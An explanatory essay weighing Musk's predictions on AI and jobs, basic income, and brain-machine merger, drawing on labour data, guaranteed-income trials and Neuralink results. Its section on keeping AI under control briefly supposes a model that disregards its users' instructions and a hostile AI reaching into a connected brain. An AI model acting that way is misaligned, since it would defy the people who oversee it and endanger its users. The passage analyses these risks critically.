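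Slow adoption is another reason for doubt, and self-driving cars are now the best example. Waymo has had working driverless taxis for years, yet has only a few thousand. Each one costs money to build, cities and states have to allow it, and an error can kill somebody. Software that writes reports has fewer obstacles, since a company can give a new model to all its staff on the day of release.

### Office workers before drivers

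Musk called self-driving cars the "most near term impact" of the technology. The evidence so far suggests that office workers have been affected instead. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a November report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. They found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

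Burning Glass and RAISE US name AI as a possible cause. They attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. That fits AI taking over junior work, but it also fits employers hiring too many people after the pandemic and then facing higher interest rates. The decline began in 2023, when AI could do far less office work than it can now, so AI is unlikely to explain the early part. The gap is also less than 1 per cent of American employment, far below 12 to 15 per cent.

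AI's ability to do such work has grown quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as design and data work, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index*. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, about twice the score of the company's Opus 5.5. The test projects are self-contained and come with a written brief, while most jobs also involve many other kinds of work.

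Self-driving cars have hardly affected drivers so far. If each of Waymo's 4,000 cars replaced three full-time drivers, the loss would be 12,000 jobs, or about 0.3 per cent of the 3.8 million. Taxi drivers in San Francisco may be affected more, because the cars are concentrated in a few cities. The number of heavy lorry drivers in the United States rose from about 1.7 million in 2015 to just over 2 million in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Musk was probably right that AI would start to affect employment within ten years, but he was wrong about which workers it would affect.

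### Whether a basic income is necessary

Musk's argument for universal basic income doesn't explain how abundance would become income for people without jobs. Cheap goods do not help a person who has no money, and the income from robots goes to whoever owns them. Abundance makes a generous payment affordable, but somebody still has to tax the owners or give everyone a share. Unlike other places with oil, Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, because the state set up the fund and passed a law to share the proceeds.

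The payment also does not have to be universal. A government facing mass unemployment could pay only people without work, subsidise low wages, hire people itself or hand out shares in companies. Supporters of a universal payment reply that it avoids the cost and humiliation of testing who deserves help, and that nobody loses it by taking a job. These are good reasons to prefer it, but they do not show that governments will have no choice. Mass unemployment would make some kind of support necessary, and Musk assumed that this support would be a universal basic income.

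Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost more than $3 trillion a year, or roughly a tenth of the economy's present output, before any savings on other benefits. The payment would be far easier to afford in the economy of abundance Musk described, so his argument gives no reason to introduce it before that abundance arrives.

### The OpenResearch trial

Elizabeth Rhodes, who sat on a panel at the same summit, was then running a small pilot study of cash payments in Oakland. It grew into one of the largest trials of its kind in the United States, run by the research organisation OpenResearch. From late 2020, researchers followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low and moderate incomes in Texas and Illinois. They chose 1,000 of them at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. The other 2,000 received $50 a month as a comparison group.

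Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, reported that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job or be looking for one. Excluding the payments, their income was about $1,500 a year lower, or about 13 cents less for each dollar of the extra $11,400 a year they received. They spent most of the freed time on leisure, and the researchers found no clear improvement in the quality of their jobs. A companion study of health found that stress fell and mental health improved in the first year, but these benefits had faded by the second.

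Nearly all the recipients kept working, which is evidence against the fear that free money makes everyone stop. But the money did not bring the better jobs and lasting peace of mind that some people had hoped for.

The trial cannot settle what would happen in the world Musk described, mainly because its participants could still get jobs and their neighbours expected them to work. Musk was asking about people whose labour nobody wants. The trial mainly measured whether people chose to work less, and those people would not have that choice. The trial's participants also knew that the money would stop after three years, and it was too little for most of them to live on, so leaving work would have been risky. The 1,000 recipients were too few to change prices, wages or taxes where they lived.

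### From basic to high income

In November 2023 Musk told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in London that there would come a point where "no job is needed", and predicted a "universal high income" rather than a basic one. He repeated the phrase at the VivaTech conference in Paris in May 2024, and said that in a benign future probably none of us would have a job. In November 2025 he told an investment forum in Washington that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years, and that money would eventually become irrelevant.

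The change follows from his 2017 premise that almost everything would get very cheap. If machines can make more than enough for everyone, there is little reason to keep the payment at subsistence level. But in Dubai, Musk presented basic income as a way for governments to deal with mass unemployment, whereas he now presents high income as an attraction of the future he hopes to build, partly with Tesla's humanoid robots. He has said much less about who would own the machines, which matters more the larger the payment is. Some things, such as houses by the sea, would also stay scarce however many robots there were, so not everyone could have them even with a high income.

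### Meaning without work

Musk thought that finding meaning without work would be a harder problem than money. "If there's no need for your labor, what's your meaning?" he asked in Dubai, and he raised the question again with Sunak and in Paris.

The best-known evidence for his view comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930. *Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933) found that the villagers did less with their free time once it was unlimited. Library loans fell by about half, although borrowing had become free. But the villagers were also very poor, living on benefits worth a fraction of their old wages, so the study cannot separate the effect of losing work from the effect of losing money.

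Retirement is a better comparison, since many pensioners live contentedly without a job. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, followed long-term unemployed Germans as they reached retirement. They still had no job and their daily lives barely changed, yet they became markedly more satisfied with their lives, probably because nobody expects a pensioner to work. If so, much of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to do what others do, and it might ease in a society where hardly anyone had a job. However, people who had never worked would lack the memory many pensioners have of being needed for decades.

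## Merging people with machines

Musk also suggested that people could stay useful by merging with machines. His argument, as CNBC Africa reported it, was mainly about speed. He argued that phones and computers already give each person a digital layer on top of the brain, but the connection to it is slow, especially for output. A fast brain-computer interface would remove that limit and could let people and machines work as one, which might solve both the control problem and the usefulness problem.

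### The digital third layer

According to Port Technology, Musk said that to some degree "we are already a cyborg" because of our phones, computers and applications. He counted these as a third layer of the mind, above the cortex, which thinks and plans, and the primal brain, which produces urges such as hunger and fear.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended a similar idea in 1998. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to remember. They argued that Otto's notebook is part of his memory because he always carries it, consults it easily and trusts what he finds there. A phone full of addresses and appointments meets the same conditions.

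An AI much smarter than its user would not meet these conditions so easily. Otto wrote the notebook himself and accepted each entry as true when he wrote it. The AI would be more like an adviser, because it would reach conclusions its user had never considered, and the company running it could change it overnight. Musk may be right that people already have a digital layer, but deep AI would not automatically become part of it.

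### Ten bits against a trillion

Musk said that computers can communicate at "a trillion bits per second", while a person typing on a phone manages about 10. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) calculated the same figure for a very fast typist, who types 120 words a minute, or two words a second. An average word has five characters, and each character carries about one bit because readers can often guess the next letter of an English text. The result is 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second.

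Few people type that fast. Zimmer (2024) reported an average of 51 words a minute, which is about 4 bits per second by the same calculation. Musk's figure is more plausible for typing with thumbs if each letter is treated as a choice among 26 equally likely letters, which takes 4.7 bits. Ten bits per second would then be about two letters a second, or 25 words a minute.

Musk's figure of a trillion bits per second for computers, by contrast, is the capacity of a hardware connection, and it includes every bit that passes, however predictable. The closest human equivalent is the capacity of the senses. Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, roughly a six-hundredth of Musk's figure. However, their estimate is for input, while Musk was complaining mostly about output.

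Musk described a limit on how fast people communicate, which ITPro reported as a limit on how fast they process information. The difference matters to his argument because a faster connection through an implant would let people express more of their thoughts if they think much faster than they type, but not if they also think at about 10 bits per second.

### Whether people think faster than they type

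Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, believe that thinking is as slow as typing. Their 2025 paper in the journal Neuron collects measurements of many human activities. For each activity, they ask how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task, such as hitting a key slightly harder.

Some of the measurements hardly involve the fingers. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 12 bits per second. A champion at memorising packs of cards reached 18 bits per second. Both were only taking information in, yet they were hardly faster than the typist.

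Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second through an implant, and that he might as well use a telephone. They call his belief that he thinks faster than this "the Musk illusion". A person could think any one of about a thousand things in the next second, and so feels able to think them all at once.

In April 2017, Musk told the blogger Tim Urban that the brain has to compress its concepts into speech or typing. Many people have felt that they had an idea before they found words for it, but an idea can feel complete and still lack detail, as people discover when they try to draw a familiar building from memory.

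One reply to Zheng and Meister is that some of their own figures are well above 10 bits per second. They list 39 for speech across 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading English. They regard such differences as small beside the gap between 10 bits per second and the billion that the senses take in. A fourfold gain would still help people who type with their thumbs, but they can get much of it by talking to the computer.

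The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble. Including them would raise the total enormously. This is a good reason to expect more from implants that control artificial limbs, but it supports Musk's argument less, since people do not need to send an AI the signals that keep them upright.

Jiang (2026) takes a middle position in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, expecting extra electrodes to bring real gains at first and much smaller ones later. Jiang distinguishes between the signals an implant can record, the brain activity software can interpret, and what the person means to say. Extra electrodes help with the first two, and can make communication faster and more accurate. But the person must still choose what to say and confirm it, since a word that is active in the brain may be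 only one of several candidates.

Jiang also points out that all the existing measurements come from people using their bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster internal stream of thought. That is fair, but Musk's premise remains only a possibility, with no evidence for it.

Better AI also makes the slow connection less of a handicap, because the better a machine understands what people want, the fewer bits they need to send it. A short sentence can convey a great deal to a listener who knows the speaker and the situation. Zheng and Meister imagine a paralysed person telling a robot "Siri: sip beer" and leaving it to work out the movements. Today's AI agents can work for hours from a paragraph of instructions.

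### What Neuralink has achieved

Musk founded Neuralink, his brain-implant company, in 2016, according to Vance in *The Merge*. He therefore already owned it when he talked about brain interfaces in Dubai. Some reports say he founded it after the interview, possibly because the Wall Street Journal revealed its existence in late March 2017.

Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant on 28 January 2024. A 2016 accident had paralysed him from the neck down, and he had been operating a screen with a stick held in his mouth. A robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. Software now translates the activity there into cursor movements, so he can play chess by thinking about where the cursor should go.

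Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reported 21 participants in January 2026. One of them used a robotic arm to feed himself. Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026) reported 26 in June, but its only source was a post on X.

*Рекорд мозга* (Antipov, 2026) reported that Neuralink announced in early October 2026 that a participant had controlled a cursor at 11.32 bits per second. The score reflects how quickly and accurately a person selects targets. On a grid of 1,024 squares, for example, each correct choice is worth 10 bits, so the record would mean slightly more than one correct square a second. The best result in a 2017 Stanford University study was 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*.

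Neuralink says its record beats most able-bodied people, who it says reach 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse. That figure depends on the test, and *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) measured only about 5 to 6 bits per second for an ordinary mouse on a different task. Antipov says nobody has independently checked the record.

The record is close to the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister predicted. This supports their prediction only weakly, because a cursor can select only one thing at a time and would slow down even a very fast thinker. The record is also far short of Musk's August 2024 forecast that Neuralink would exceed the world record "by orders of magnitude in the years to come".

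In *Think Fast*, a rival company, Paradromics, advertises that its device can carry more than 200 bits of information per second. That does not show that a person can decide what to say twenty times faster than a typist.

The training behind Neuralink's record may matter more to patients than the record itself. Brain signals drift, so the software that interprets them gradually becomes less accurate. Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings to find patterns that stay stable. Antipov reports that some users then needed about ten minutes of recalibration a week, down from ten minutes a day.

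### Restoring speech and exceeding it

On 28 October 2026 Neuralink published its first results for speech. A patient with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys control of the muscles, produced 75 words a minute in the first week after surgery. The software chose from a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got 5.8 per cent of the patient's words wrong. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, points out that Neuralink has not said whether 75 words a minute was the patient's average or top speed, or whether the patient was reading set sentences.

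University teams had already achieved similar speeds. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, reported 78 words a minute in 2023. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, have much better evidence of everyday use. By June 2026, their patient, who also has ALS, had used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months and produced more than 180,000 sentences. UC Davis Health (2026) says he can use it to communicate and work without researchers present.

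These results are wonderful for people who cannot speak, but a healthy person who had the brain surgery would, for now, communicate more slowly this way than by talking. By the calculation used for the typist, 75 words a minute is about 6 bits per second, less than half the 13 that Zheng and Meister give for a narrator speaking at a comfortable pace.

Even some paralysed people could write faster by dictation than through a brain implant. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a participant who typed 22 words a minute through an implant but could still talk. He may have good reasons to prefer silent typing, such as privacy.

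Musk has set a goal beyond restoring lost abilities. In January 2024 he asked people to imagine Stephen Hawking communicating "faster than a speed typist or auctioneer" (Fortune, 2024). Reaching an auctioneer's speed would be an extraordinary achievement, but people can already speak that fast, and the merger Musk described in Dubai would require much faster communication.

Merging people with machines might also require putting information into the brain, and Neuralink has made less progress on that. In June 2025, Musk promised the first implants for restoring vision within 6 to 12 months. AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight* found in October 2026 that the company had still not announced implanting one in a person.

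Experts whom journalists consulted after the interview were sceptical. The Guardian asked on 15 February 2017 whether Musk was right, and Panagiotis Artemiadis, an engineer at Arizona State University, answered "no", according to ASU Fulton Schools' *Elon Musk Says Humans Must Become Cyborgs to Stay Relevant*. He was steering groups of drones with a 128-electrode cap, which let him detect the intention to close a hand or move an elbow, but nothing more complex. Implants that decode speech have since passed that limit, though they record from inside the skull.

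Another expert, Pedram Mohseni of Case Western Reserve University, called Musk's plan to read thoughts directly "pie-in-the-sky stuff" in a quotation posted on MetaFilter in January 2018. This criticism has proved more accurate, because Neuralink's speech system detects a patient's attempts to pronounce words, which are much easier to identify than unspoken thoughts. However, Jiang notes that researchers have begun to reconstruct the meaning of language that people only imagine.

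### Would a faster link keep AI under control?

Even if Neuralink succeeded completely and people could send their thoughts at any speed, it is hard to see why this would change an AI's goals, which developers shape in training. A person connected to the finished model could instruct it faster, but a model that disregards typed instructions could disregard these too. If the link ran both ways, a hostile AI would also gain access to the user's brain.

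The person would also be unable to follow what the machine was doing. By Musk's figures, a computer can transmit 100 billion bits for every bit that a person types. An implant a thousand times faster than thumbs would reduce that ratio to 100 million to one. People could still approve or forbid the most important decisions, as managers do, but each answer takes only one bit, so a button is fast enough, provided the machine obeys it.

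Faster communication could help people explain what they want. Written instructions leave a lot out, and an AI may follow them in ways their author would hate. Jiang lists emotions, fatigue and the brain's own error signals among the things a better implant might detect. An AI that detected its user's alarm could pause before the user put the objection into words. It would have to be careful, though, because people often have an impulse and then decide against it.

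Musk's strongest argument for the merger is that people who are part of the system keep a say in it. He has compared the merger to the brain, where the cortex is much smarter than the primal brain but spends a lot of effort satisfying its urges. A digital layer could serve the two older layers in the same way. Its intelligence would be people's own, so they would not have to control a separate and superior being.

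The comparison is imperfect because an AI can run in a data centre with nobody attached, while the cortex cannot work without the rest of the brain. People would keep a say in the AI's decisions only while it depended on them or somebody enforced their involvement. Musk's own argument about competition suggests that companies would be tempted to remove them, since waiting for human approval slows an AI down. Governments could make approval compulsory, but that rule would work equally well if people used keyboards instead of implants.

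Merging would also have to include every powerful AI. If a thousand laboratories connected their systems to people and one did not, the unconnected system would be as dangerous as before. Some of the merged people might also be dangerous, such as a dictator with a superhuman mind.

### Would it keep people useful?

Milford (2017), a roboticist writing a few weeks after the interview, doubted that merging would keep people relevant, partly because of the role the human brain would play in the partnership. A person is useful in such a partnership only if they contribute something the machine lacks, which a faster connection can deliver sooner but cannot create.

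Chess shows how this can change. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament in which people and machines could work together, beating grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were good at deciding which program to trust and which positions to examine more deeply. Chess programs have since become so strong that players, though no worse at communicating with their computers, rarely have advice that would improve the programs' moves.

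Office work has not reached that point. The models that Epoch AI tested in 2026 still made mistakes that its staff had to find and correct, so people and AI can do better together than AI alone. A faster link might make this cooperation more pleasant, but people spend most of the time reading the work and judging whether it is right, and an implant that only speeds up output would do little to help with that.

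Zheng and Meister expect that machines will eventually work at thousands of bits per second on roads and in other places now designed for people. They compare people who remain in those places to snails crossing a highway. An implant would help them keep up only if it made them think faster, which is much more than Musk called for in Dubai.
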